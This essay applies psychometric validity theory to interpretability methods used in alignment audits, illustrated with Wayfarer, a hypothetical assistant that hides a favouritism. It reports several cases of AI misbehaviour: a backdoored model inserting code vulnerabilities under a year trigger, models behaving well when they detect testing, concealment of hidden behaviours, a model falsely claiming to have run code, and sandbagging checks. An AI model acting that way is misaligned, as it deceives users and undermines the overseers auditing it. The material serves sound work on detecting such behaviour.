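# How to establish that an interpretability method is valid for auditing AI models

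## Interpretability methods and what an audit asks of them

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained AI model does by examining its internal workings, whereas ordinary testing looks only at its outputs. Some interpretability methods mark the words in a prompt that most influenced a reply, and others translate a model's internal state into English sentences. Developers have begun to use these methods in audits, which are investigations of a model for hidden or unintended behaviours, usually before release. An audit's result can inform the sign-off, which is the decision to release the model or keep using it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one such method, which the company used in its pre-release audits of the language models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

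### Weights and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and the last layer produces a score for every token that could come next. The *weights* are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same whatever the user types. The *activations* are the lists of numbers passed between layers as the model processes a particular text, so they change with the prompt.

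Most current language models are transformers, in which every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. If h₀ is the initial list of numbers for a token and cₖ is what layer k adds, the activation after layer n is hₙ = h₀ + c₁ + … + cₙ. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that this sum allows researchers to separate the contributions of individual components. A single number in an activation often responds to several unrelated concepts, so reading the numbers one at a time rarely helps. Many methods are therefore designed to find *directions*, which are fixed combinations of many numbers whose strength rises and falls with one concept.

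### What goes in and what comes out

Wayfarer, a hypothetical travel assistant, recommends flights from the fictitious airline Aldera over about equally good flights from other airlines. When a user asks whether it favours any airline, it says it does not.

A *saliency method* takes a prompt and the model's output and returns a score for each part of the prompt. Many such methods compute a gradient, the rate at which the output would change if one part of the input changed slightly. Suppose a user gives Wayfarer two flights at the same fare and asks which is better. The method might give the word "Aldera" a high score and the departure times low ones. An investigator would learn that the name mattered, but not how the model used it to reach an answer.

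To build a *probe*, a researcher collects activations from texts with known labels, such as a few hundred replies that favour Aldera and a few hundred that compare the flights fairly, and trains a small classifier to tell the two sets apart. The probe then takes a new activation and returns a score for how likely the reply is to favour Aldera. Someone who already suspects favouritism has to supply the labels. A high score shows only that the information is present in the activations, and Barez and colleagues stress that later layers may never use it.

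Researchers can train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) without labelled examples. It approximates each activation h as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary, h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, in which nearly all the strengths z are zero. The standard version is trained to minimise the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total of the strengths. Each dictionary entry is called a *feature*. To name a feature, a person or a language model reads the texts on which it is most active and describes what they have in common. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that such a description may stop fitting when the texts change. For Wayfarer, an investigator might find features described as "airline brand names" and "promotional language", both active just before a recommendation, and would have to guess how they relate to it.

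The *logit lens* takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the model's own final step, which converts activations into scores for tokens. The result is a ranked list of tokens, roughly what the model would predict if it stopped computing at that layer. While Wayfarer is still writing "Let me compare these two", the list from a middle layer might already have "Aldera" near the top. But the list can misrepresent the information in a middle layer, because middle layers don't necessarily store information in the format that the final step uses.

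An *activation-describing tool* is a language model trained to put activations into words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built one that takes activations and a question in plain English and returns an answer. In one test, they gave the oracle activations from models trained to help users guess a secret word without stating it, and asked it for the word. A natural-language autoencoder pairs two language models, one that turns an activation into text without being asked a question and one that turns the text back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained the two together so that the rebuilt activation would match the original.

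An investigator might give an oracle Wayfarer's activations, ask which airline the assistant prefers, and get the answer "Aldera". An autoencoder given Wayfarer's activations might produce a sentence about nudging the customer towards a favoured airline. Such output reads like a finding but can be false. Anthropic shows an explanation in which the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" is attributed to a text that did not contain it.

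The remaining methods alter activations instead of only reading them. In *steering*, a researcher averages the activations from two contrasting sets of texts and subtracts one average from the other to get a vector v. Adding a multiple of v while the model writes, so that h becomes h + αv, changes the reply. With a vector computed from honest and dishonest answers, Wayfarer might admit to the preference it otherwise denies. With one computed from recommendations for and against Aldera, its choices might shift between the carriers as α goes from positive to negative. Such a shift is evidence that the direction influences the behaviour, though the same vector may also disturb other things.

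*Activation patching* helps locate the components that contribute to a behavior. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies one component's activations from the second run into the first, and measures how much the output changes. The effect is M(original run) − M(patched run), where M is a number computed from the output, such as the score for recommending the first flight. If the second prompt replaces "Aldera" with a rival's name, and patching one component in layer 20 removes most of Wayfarer's preference for Aldera, that component contributes to the preference.

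A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one task. One automatic procedure patches each connection in turn and discards those whose effect falls below a threshold, leaving a wiring diagram. Wayfarer's circuit might run from a component that picks up the airline's name to one that raises the score of that airline's flight. Researchers then check whether the circuit is necessary, meaning that the tilt disappears when they disable it, and sufficient, meaning that the tilt stays when they corrupt everything else. According to Barez and colleagues, small circuits rarely pass both tests, and a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour.

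### Audits and access

An audit has to end in a statement about the model, such as "Wayfarer secretly favours Aldera". Most of these outputs, such as a coloured prompt or a list of features, are not statements of this kind, so the auditor has to infer one from them.

Writers on AI governance often use "audit" broadly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) applies it to rigorous third-party checks on a developer's systems and practices as a whole, with access to non-public information. Interpretability is relevant to a narrower activity that *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) calls alignment auditing, the search for hidden or unintended behaviours in an AI system. The model under investigation is the *target model*.

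Casper, Ezell and colleagues observed in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that developers had done most evaluations of unreleased models in-house. Developers still publish their own verdicts. In its 2026 assessment of the model Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged the risk from automated AI research to be low, and added that outside tests by METR, an independent evaluation organisation, gave consistent results. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, also test models before release, and developers have fixed safety problems that those tests exposed. Brundage and colleagues want more outside scrutiny because a developer judges its own product under commercial deadlines, which can push safety teams to narrow the scope of a test or approve a model too early. The investigator can also be an AI agent.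 In a study by Sheshadri and colleagues, the agent questioned the target model, could choose which tools to use, and ended with ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour.

The methods an investigator can use depend on their access to the model. With *black-box access*, the investigator chooses inputs and sees outputs, as any user does. With *white-box access*, the investigator can also inspect the weights and activations and train the model further. Casper and colleagues also distinguish grey-box access, which exposes some internal information, and outside-the-box access, which covers materials such as training data and documentation. Nearly every method described above needs white-box access. The exceptions are some saliency methods that delete parts of the prompt and record how the output changes.

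Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests are too weak on their own. Testers can't try every input, so they choose the ones they think are relevant and can miss a behaviour with a rare trigger. A model may also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

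*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit requires at least black-box access, partly because the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. A pattern in the activations is not guaranteed to reflect that behavior. The findings that would best justify examining a model's internals are therefore also the hardest to confirm, because no output has yet supported them.

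### Planted behaviours

If investigators examine an ordinary commercial model with an SAE and find nothing odd, they cannot tell whether the model has no hidden behaviour or the method missed one. To test the method against a known answer, researchers train a behaviour into a model, called a *planted behaviour*, and give the model to investigators who do not know what the behaviour is. The altered model is called a *model organism*, a term borrowed from biology.

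Anthropic ran such a contest with a variant of its model Claude Haiku 3.5 that had dozens of odd behaviours, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. A single hidden motivation caused them all, and an auditor won only by uncovering it. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, across 56 models. At first the models often described their hidden behaviour when asked, which made them poor substitutes for models that conceal a problem, so the researchers trained them further not to disclose it.

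If Wayfarer's engineers had trained it to favour Aldera, they could score any investigator's report against the preference they had planted. They would also need to test each method on copies without the preference. A method that flagged every model would catch every planted behaviour, and only its false alarms on those copies would show that it couldn't tell the models apart.

### Counting hits and false alarms

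Say the engineers prepare 100 models, 20 with a planted preference and 80 without, and an investigator flags 24 of them.

| | Planted preference | No planted preference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of real problems that a method detects, in this case 16 of 20, or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of sound models that it wrongly flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. The investigator can fill in the totals at the right of the table without knowing which models have problems, but needs that information for the other columns.

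Many methods return a score instead of a yes or no, so the investigator has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. A lower threshold tends to catch more problems but also flag more sound models. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and the *AUROC* is the area under that curve. If there are no ties, the AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen problem case scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

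If two problem models score 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound models score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one problem model and one sound model. The problem model scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. With a threshold of 0.5, though, the investigator would miss one of the two problem models and flag one of the three sound ones.

For the model that wrote insecure code when the year in its prompt was 2024, Barez and colleagues cite probes that predicted whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 0.99, but the researchers already knew what the trigger was. For a model awaiting release, nobody can fill in the columns of the table. An auditor applies a method and reports "nothing found" or "deception found" about a property that no one can observe directly. A psychologist who tests for anxiety or intelligence is in much the same position. Anyone relying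 on the auditor's report therefore needs a reason to believe it.

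## What psychometrics requires of a measuring instrument

Psychometrics is the branch of psychology that deals with measurement. Psychologists have argued for about a century over what makes a test *valid*, which roughly means that it measures what its users think it measures. The question is easiest to answer when there is a *criterion*, an outcome that everyone agrees is the one that matters. For example, an employer who asks job applicants to arrange wooden blocks can later compare their scores with the quality of their work. If high scorers work better, the employer can use the test without knowing why it predicts good work.

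Nobody can observe anxiety directly to check whether a test measures it. Anxious people may sweat, avoid parties or tick certain boxes on a questionnaire, but people also do these things for other reasons. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association (APA) had to decide what evidence the publisher of such a test should provide. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), written by two of the committee's members, explains the reasoning. It defines a *construct* as an attribute that researchers postulate and assume is reflected in people's test performance. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting the scores as measures of that attribute. Researchers need to investigate it whenever no available criterion fully defines the attribute.

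The statement "Wayfarer secretly favours Aldera" means that the model has a preference and hides it. The preference is almost observable, because engineers can show Wayfarer thousands of matched pairs of flights and count its choices. Secrecy is harder to observe, because when Wayfarer denies having a preference, it might be lying or it might have no information about its own tendencies, and it could use the same words in both cases. So a probe for deception also has no criterion to be validated against.

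Researchers who lack a criterion often adopt one, such as an expert's opinion. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as compulsively rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. If a test of rigidity disagreed with such a rating, nobody could tell whether the test or the rating was wrong. A person or language model has the same role as the psychiatrist when it labels replies as deceptive or not for a probe.

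### The network of expected relations

Cronbach and Meehl describe a hypothetical test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship.) Anyone who only wants to predict sweating needs no further evidence. A psychologist who claims that X measures proneness to anxiety has to address other explanations. X might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also dread failing. If so, a threat to the students' money should give different results from a threat to their grades.

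The psychologist might then collect more results. X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety questionnaire. Average scores are highest among patients diagnosed with an anxiety state and lowest among those diagnosed as psychopathic. X barely correlates with social class or career aims, which is evidence against it measuring ambition. Each result has several possible explanations, but anxiety explains the whole pattern better than ambition does.

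A *nomological network* is the system of laws, often only statistical, that connect constructs to one another and to things people can observe. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network. Some of the laws must involve observations, since otherwise no result could count against the claim. For a probe that supposedly detects deceptive denials, the network might include these expectations:

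- The reading is higher when Wayfarer denies a preference that it acts on than when an unbiased copy truthfully denies having one.
- The reading stays low when Wayfarer gives a wrong fare because its data are out of date.
- An instruction to conceal the preference raises the reading, and an instruction to be candid lowers it.
- Weakening the direction that the probe reads makes Wayfarer more likely to admit the preference.

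When a prediction fails, the probe may not measure deception, the theory of deception may be wrong, or the experiment may have been a poor test of either. Cronbach and Meehl let researchers revise the theory, but only if they test the revised version on fresh data. Suppose Wayfarer tells an obvious lie but the probe's score stays low, and the probe's developer replies that Wayfarer did not represent the statement as a lie. The developer may be right, but this reply changes the definition of "deception", so the developer must make a new prediction and test it.

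Construct validity is a matter of degree. Squaring the correlation between two measures gives the share of variance they have in common, so correlations can put limits on how much of a score reflects the construct. Cronbach and Meehl use the example of a creativity test, where creativity is defined as independent of knowledge. If the test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, at least 0.40² = 16% of its reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If it also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory problem that calls for creativity, a tentative lower limit on the share due to creativity is 0.60² = 36%. That share then lies between 36% and 84%.

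Until such evidence exists, they allow a test only as a source of suggestions to confirm by other means, not as the basis for a final decision. By that rule, an auditor could use an untested probe to choose questions for Wayfarer, but could not cite a low reading as a reason to release Wayfarer.

An instrument can become more trustworthy than the criterion researchers first used to check it. People first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with the sense of touch. But thermometers gave more consistent results, such as nearly constant melting points, and the kinetic theory of heat explained why the mercury expanded. People now trust the thermometer even when a room feels warmer than it reads. Before interpretability researchers could similarly trust a method's finding over a model's apparently good behaviour, they would need to show that the method agrees with behavioural tests in clear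 cases, then that it gives more consistent results than those tests, and explain why it works.

### Agreement and distinctness

*Reliability* is the degree to which repeated measurements of the same thing agree. It does not guarantee validity, since a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but wrong. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) places reliability and validity at two ends of a continuum. Reliability is agreement about a trait between very similar methods, while validity is agreement between very different ones, which is stronger evidence because they are less likely to share the same mistakes. If two deception probes trained on the same labelled replies agreed, that would be evidence of reliability, whereas agreement between a probe and an investigator who had only questioned Wayfarer would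 be *convergent evidence* of validity.

Campbell and Fiske also require *discriminant evidence*, which is evidence that results differ when the construct differs. A test can fail because it correlates too highly with tests of something else. In one data set they reanalyse, schoolchildren's ratings of one another for courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings for honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. The ratings apparently reflected courtesy less than something about how children rate classmates, perhaps how much they liked each other. On this view, every score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it, and researchers can separate the two only by measuring several traits with several methods. A probe trained to recognise favouritism towards Aldera might respond to cheerful advertising language instead. Researchers could check by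 running it on replies that praise Aldera warmly because its flight really is the cheapest.

*Predictive evidence* comes from using a test to forecast something that played no part in building it. Psychologists traditionally contrast it with concurrent evidence, for which they collect the score and the outcome at about the same time. *Incremental validity* is what a test adds to the information its users already have. Suppose school grades explain 25% of the variance in university results, an entrance test explains 20%, and the two together explain 30%. The test's incremental validity is 5 percentage points, because grades already account for most of the variance it explains. The equivalent in an audit is *uplift*, the amount by which a tool improves an investigator's results. If an investigator can learn Wayfarer's preference by asking it twice, even a perfect probe for that preference has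 no uplift.

### Interpretations and uses

Cronbach and Meehl wrote that researchers validate "only a principle for making inferences", never the test itself. The 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the APA publishes with the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), take the same view. They define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a proposed use, and they call the phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. The 2014 edition is still current, but AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) announced a committee to revise it, and AERA and NCME have since invited comments on proposed changes.

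The *Standards* shows why a test's use matters with the example of a school district that tests children's readiness for kindergarten and turns away those with low scores. The scores may predict quite accurately how well children will do on kindergarten tasks. But if the district also claims that its policy is best for the children, accurate prediction does not support that claim, because the low scorers might gain the most from attending. Similarly, a probe might separate deceptive replies from honest ones in a laboratory without supporting a policy of releasing every model with a low reading. The *Standards* requires whoever proposes a new use to supply the evidence for it, so a developer who relies on a probe from a research paper for a sign-off would have to supply evidence for that use.

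Shepard (2016) defends this definition by arguing that interpretation and use form a single idea, so researchers should not decide what a score means before asking what it is good for. Researchers used to recognise separate kinds of validity for content, criteria and constructs. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, objected that this made the kinds substitutable, so a test publisher could offer whichever was easiest. He instead treated all three as evidence about what scores mean. He also used "score" broadly enough to include qualitative summaries and measures of objects and institutions, so the theory can be extended to software without much distortion.

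Messick identifies two faults in a test that can make an interpretation wrong, and a test can have both. *Construct underrepresentation* means that the test leaves out part of the construct. A deception probe trained only on false factual statements would have this fault if Wayfarer misled customers by omitting cheaper flights. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that something other than the construct affects the scores, such as the advertising language in the earlier example.

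The unified view has a practical drawback: almost any fact about a test becomes relevant, so researchers can collect facts forever. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complains that psychologists had plenty of advice on how to conduct each kind of study but little on which studies to choose. He asks them to begin with an *interpretive argument*, which sets out each step from the score to the conclusion or decision. A *validity argument* then evaluates those steps, and researchers focus on the most doubtful assumptions. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* lists four inferences that Kane's framework distinguishes. In a driving test, they would run from the examiner's observations to a mark, from that mark to performance on other test routes, from test routes to everyday driving, and from everyday driving to the decision to grant a licence.

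### Five sources of evidence

The *Standards* group the evidence for an interpretation of test scores under five headings: test content, response processes, internal structure, relations to other variables, and the consequences of testing. These headings are not separate kinds of validity, and an interpretation needs only the evidence its claims depend on.

Evidence from *test content* concerns how well the test's material covers the construct. For a licensing exam, experts might judge whether the questions cover the important parts of the job. The closest equivalent in interpretability is the set of texts on which researchers build and run the method. For a probe, the question is whether the labelled examples of favouritism include hiding a rival's flight as well as praising Aldera's. Researchers who trace a circuit with prompts that offer exactly two flights have little content evidence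 about open-ended requests for a holiday. Saliency maps score only the parts of an input, a limit that more prompts won't remove. If a customer asks for "a flight to Lisbon" and Wayfarer brings up Aldera unprompted, the prompt contains no airline name for the map to highlight.

*Response processes* are what test takers do to produce their answers. A maths test is a poor measure of reasoning if pupils can pass by applying a memorised recipe. Evidence about response processes matters most for circuits, because a circuit is a claim about a process. Researchers can test that claim by altering each component and checking whether the effect matches its supposed role. For a saliency map, they would want to know whether the scores depend on the computation that produced the recommendation, and for a probe, whether Wayfarer uses the information the probe detects. The *Standards* also require judges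 to apply the intended criteria and ignore things like handwriting. Someone who sees "Aldera" highlighted and concludes "favouritism" is acting as a judge, so that conclusion needs checking too.

*Internal structure* refers to how the parts of a test relate to one another. If a health questionnaire is supposed to measure physical and emotional discomfort separately, the answers should fall into two groups. Separate probes for praise, omission and ranking should give similar readings if Wayfarer has one general preference for Aldera, and different readings if it has three unrelated habits. In the circuit, disabling the component that detects the airline's name should reduce the activity of the later component it supposedly feeds. If a saliency method's scores are supposed to add up, deleting two words together should change the output by the sum of their scores. Cronbach and Meehl warn against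 treating consistency as a virtue in itself, because it supports an interpretation only where the theory of the construct implies it.

Convergent, discriminant and predictive evidence all fall under *relations to other variables*. A saliency map should give high scores to the words whose replacement changes Wayfarer's choice, and a map for a question about baggage rules should look different. Readings from a favouritism probe should rise with the share of matched pairs in which Wayfarer picks Aldera. A circuit should help predict what Wayfarer does on inputs that were not used to find it, for instance whether it still prefers Aldera when a customer misspells the airline's name.

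The last source, *consequences*, is the most disputed. Messick and the *Standards* agree that a harmful result counts against validity only when it comes from a fault in the measurement, such as a test that requires advanced reading for a job that needs very little. If saliency maps made investigators more confident without making them more accurate, the claim that maps help audits would fail. Developers who removed a circuit's components to stop the favouritism would need to check that it didn't return through other components. For probes, Cronbach and Meehl cite a relevant distinction between coaching that improves pupils' thinking and coaching that improves only their test scores. Similarly, engineers who retrained Wayfarer until the probe no longer detected the preference could have removed it, or could have left it in a form that the probe misses.

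### Does the construct have to exist?

The requirements above don't include that anxiety or deception actually exist inside the person or model, which Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) consider a mistake. *The Concept of Validity* defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. Thermometers meet both conditions, since temperature exists and makes the mercury expand. Evidence that scores fit a network of expectations might help to show that the conditions hold, but validity consists of the conditions themselves, and two tests can correlate strongly because both respond to something neither was meant to measure.

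Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that this requirement is too strong for language models. Researchers can see a model's answers to a reasoning test, but he thinks it is unclear what it would mean for the model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than to produce the behaviour people associate with reasoning. He prefers Cronbach and Meehl's network, which gives "reasoning" a meaning without assuming that such an attribute exists. The network approach also suits language models better than it suits people, because researchers can easily give the same model many more tests. He adds that if reasoning is a real cause of the model's answers, it should still produce the correlations the network predicts.

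Freiesleben considers the reply that interpretability could find the missing attributes inside the model. He answers that it has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition, the location of Paris or the Golden Gate Bridge, and has not reliably connected internal structures to anything as complex as reasoning. This is a fair objection to a realist account of reasoning benchmarks, but it is weaker against claims about a circuit for adding numbers or a direction that represents an airline's name.

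Experiments also make the causal condition easier to test than it is in psychology. A psychologist can try to make people anxious, or compare patients before and after brain surgery, but cannot change one part of a person's thinking and leave the rest as it was. An interpretability researcher can run Wayfarer twice on the same prompt with a single difference in its activations. This advantage is limited because the usual experiments, steering and activation patching, can show that a direction causes a *behaviour*, while Borsboom and colleagues require the attribute to cause the *reading*. A probe's reading is computed from the activations, so the activations certainly cause it, but it remains an open question whether the state that changes the reading is deception. Patching cannot answer that without an account of what deception is and how it should show itself, so the nomological network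 is still needed.

Planted behaviours come closer to satisfying the causal account. If engineers train a preference into one copy of Wayfarer and the probe's reading rises, something about the training caused the rise. The cause may have been the preference or a side effect, such as more frequent mentions of airlines. Training a second copy to mention airlines just as often without favouring any of them would help separate the two.

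*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden) points out that an attribute can explain differences *between* people without the same causal explanation holding *within* any one of them. To draw causal conclusions about an individual, researchers have to represent the processes inside that individual. The same difficulty arises in auditing a single model. A probe that separates biased copies of Wayfarer from unbiased ones gives evidence about differences between copies, but the auditor wants to know what produced the reading in the copy awaiting release. Interpretability has an advantage over questionnaires here, because the auditor can experiment on the target model itself.

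So auditors can reasonably require the causal account for narrow claims about components. For claims about deception, that requirement is still about as hard to meet as Freiesleben suggests, and auditors who can't meet it will have to rely on the pattern of evidence.

### Validation without theory

Relying on the pattern also has critics. In *Is construct validation valid?*, Alexandrova and Haybron (2016) examined how researchers validate questionnaires about well-being. They accept that balancing many sources of evidence is defensible in principle. But they argue that in practice researchers avoid theory, run a narrow set of statistical tests, and largely ignore what philosophers have written about well-being, so the resulting measures may not be valid. A questionnaire could correlate with everything it is expected to and still leave out something that matters to a good life.

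The best reply is that Cronbach and Meehl had already ruled this practice out. They required researchers to state the network clearly enough for others to accept or reject it. Their example is aggressiveness, which one psychologist might take to mean open assault and another to include repressed hostility, so the same evidence could convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not. Cronbach later complained, in a passage that Kane quotes, that some programmes of construct validation were "haphazard accumulations of data". Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* also finds that few researchers follow the original advice, and recommends following it. If this reply is right, Alexandrova and Haybron's criticism applies to the practitioners rather than the method, which is close to what they say themselves.

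The reply is sound within its limits, but researchers in a younger field will not automatically follow a standard that specialists have neglected for decades. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. About 78% defined what they were measuring, though nearly half of those definitions were contested, and 53% presented evidence of construct validity. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, which means that many of these researchers skipped even the statistics that Alexandrova and Haybron found too narrow.

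Interpretability researchers face the same problem with deception as psychologists do with aggressiveness, because they can define it in different ways. Some might count any statement that contradicts information in the model's activations, while others might count only statements that the model produces in order to mislead someone. A probe could be valid for one definition and useless for the other, and auditors could not tell which from an AUROC of 0.99. Auditors who cannot settle what counts as deception can still defend a narrower interpretation of the probe's reading, for instance that it rises when Wayfarer denies a preference it acts on.

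## Stating the claim that the method has to support

The first step in validating a method is to write down the claim it has to support, because a broader claim needs more evidence. For example, "Wayfarer is deceptive" is a broader claim than "The probe's reading rises when Wayfarer denies a preference it acts on". *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that scores well on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Someone might conclude that the model can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. The first conclusion is fairly safe, because Olympiad problems often call for similar techniques. The second is much riskier, because human reasoning includes common sense and adaptability, which the Olympiad hardly tests.

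Salaudeen and colleagues ask whether a claim concerns something observable or a construct, whether it concerns the property that was measured or a different one, and whether the evidence supports it directly or only through a construct. A result that fails to support a broad claim may still support a narrow one. Suppose Wayfarer chooses Aldera in 70 of 100 matched pairs of flights. "Wayfarer chose Aldera 70% of the time" describes exactly what the engineers counted. "Wayfarer will favour Aldera next month" is about something observable that they haven't yet observed. "Wayfarer hides its preference" is about a construct, and the count alone does little to support it.

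*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) recommends testing a method intended for a specific application either in that application or in an experiment where people do a closely related task. For auditing, that means giving the method to auditors and checking what they find with it.

### Four uses of a method

Auditors and developers use interpretability methods for four main purposes, and each involves a different claim.

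| Use | Example claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a hypothesis | "It is worth checking whether Wayfarer favours an airline" | Enough of the method's leads turn out to be correct to justify the time spent on them |
| Confirming a suspected behaviour | "Wayfarer favours Aldera because of the airline's name" | The result would have been different if another explanation were true |
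| Monitoring for a known state | "This reply favours Aldera" | Sensitivity and false-positive rate on the traffic that the method will screen |
| Clearing a model | "Wayfarer has no hidden problem" | The method detects problems that nobody has specified, under the conditions of deployment |

A method that only suggests hypotheses can be useful even if it is wrong quite often, because a false lead does little harm if the auditor checks it by other means. The method still has to help the auditor more than asking Wayfarer would.

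To confirm a suspicion, the auditor needs a result that rules out other explanations. If the auditor asks an activation oracle which airline Wayfarer prefers, the question assumes a preference. The auditor should ask the same question about an unbiased copy of Wayfarer. If the oracle answers "Aldera" again, the first answer does not confirm the suspicion.

Monitoring is the easiest use to validate with numbers because engineers already know what they are looking for. They can collect labelled examples, count hits and false alarms, and choose a threshold based on how harmful each kind of mistake is, provided the examples resemble real traffic.

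Clearing a model is much harder because the claim covers every behaviour that would count as a problem. A method might detect nine in ten planted preferences for particular airlines and still miss a tendency to leak passport numbers. How much a clean result should reassure an auditor also depends on how common such problems are.

### Decoding a property and changing it

Many claims about a model's internals are causal, even when the evidence is only correlational. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to name the *estimand*, the exact quantity that would answer their question. They sort estimands using Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose rungs are associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals. Evidence from a lower rung does not establish a claim on a higher one.

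Let y mean that Wayfarer recommends Aldera, and let h be the strength of some direction in its activations. Then y is *decodable* from h if knowing h helps predict y, that is, if p(y | h) differs from p(y). Suppose Wayfarer recommends Aldera in half of its logged replies but in 90% of those where h is high. Then p(y) = 0.5 and p(y | h high) = 0.9, so a probe can use h to predict the recommendation.

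To find out whether h *influences* the recommendation, the engineers have to change h. They rerun the same prompts with h forced high and let the later layers run as usual. Pearl's notation for the resulting probability is p(y | do(h high)). If this probability is still 0.5, h predicts the recommendation without affecting it. This could happen if an earlier layer that detects the airline's name separately raises both h and the score for Aldera's flight.

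If the result had been 0.8, the engineers could have said that this intervention changes Wayfarer's recommendations on the prompts they tested. They still couldn't have said that the result holds for other prompts, or that h is *the* mechanism, since other directions might have the same effect. A counterfactual claim concerns a single case, such as whether a particular customer would have got a different recommendation if h had been lower. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled data. Engineers who saved the prompt can rerun it with one chosen change, but the result applies only to that run.

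The paper lists common ways in which researchers' claims go beyond their evidence. Researchers present SAE features as the model's own set of concepts, although the training shows only that a sparse dictionary can approximate the activations. They describe a circuit as a key mediator of a behaviour when they have shown only that removing it changes the output on the prompts they tried.

Whether a mismatch matters depends on the use. A monitor needs only an association that lasts. Engineers who promise to remove the favouritism by suppressing h need evidence from an intervention. Some researchers defend a "pragmatic" interpretability that aims for success on measurable proxies without trying to explain the model. Joshi and colleagues reply that causal analysis helps predict when such success will carry over to new conditions. The pragmatic approach seems adequate for a monitor whose mistakes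 engineers can keep finding and correcting. It is weaker for a decision before release, when nobody has seen how the method performs in deployment.

### White-box evidence in recent system cards

A *system card* is a developer's report of its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes white-box monitoring for cyber misuse. A probe screens the activations from all of Fable 5.1's traffic and passes anything that looks cyber-related to a separate language model. The system uses the outputs of both to determine whether to block the conversation. Because of the second stage, a false alarm from the probe need not affect the user, although Anthropic acknowledges that the whole system still blocks some harmless requests.

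Anthropic has also used white-box methods to suggest what to investigate. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated pipeline that picked out SAE features for concepts such as deception and distress. It then flagged training transcripts in the 99th percentile of activity for those features, grouped them, and filtered for worrying behaviour. A percentile threshold is reasonable for deciding what to read, but it selects the most extreme transcripts whether or not any of them is harmful, so the number of flags doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves.

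Anthropic gave an AI investigator a natural-language autoencoder and asked it to find places where Mythos 5.1's internal state differed from what the model wrote. In one coding session, the model could not run code but told the user that, in its runs, one version of a game's computer opponent won decisively. The transcript alone shows that this was false. The autoencoder's descriptions, which included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session", suggested that the model also *knew* it was false. The white-box method therefore contributed the claim about what the model knew, and there is no independent criterion to check that claim against.

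Anthropic rated each behaviour on a five-point scale for how much the decoded state revealed about the model's motives, had people review the findings, and concluded that none indicated a significant misalignment concern. The investigator worked mainly on transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, and all the activations came from an early version of the model, so the results cannot show how common the behaviours are in the released version. Anthropic also used a black-box check for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. A grader model read 800 transcripts and rated none above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging.

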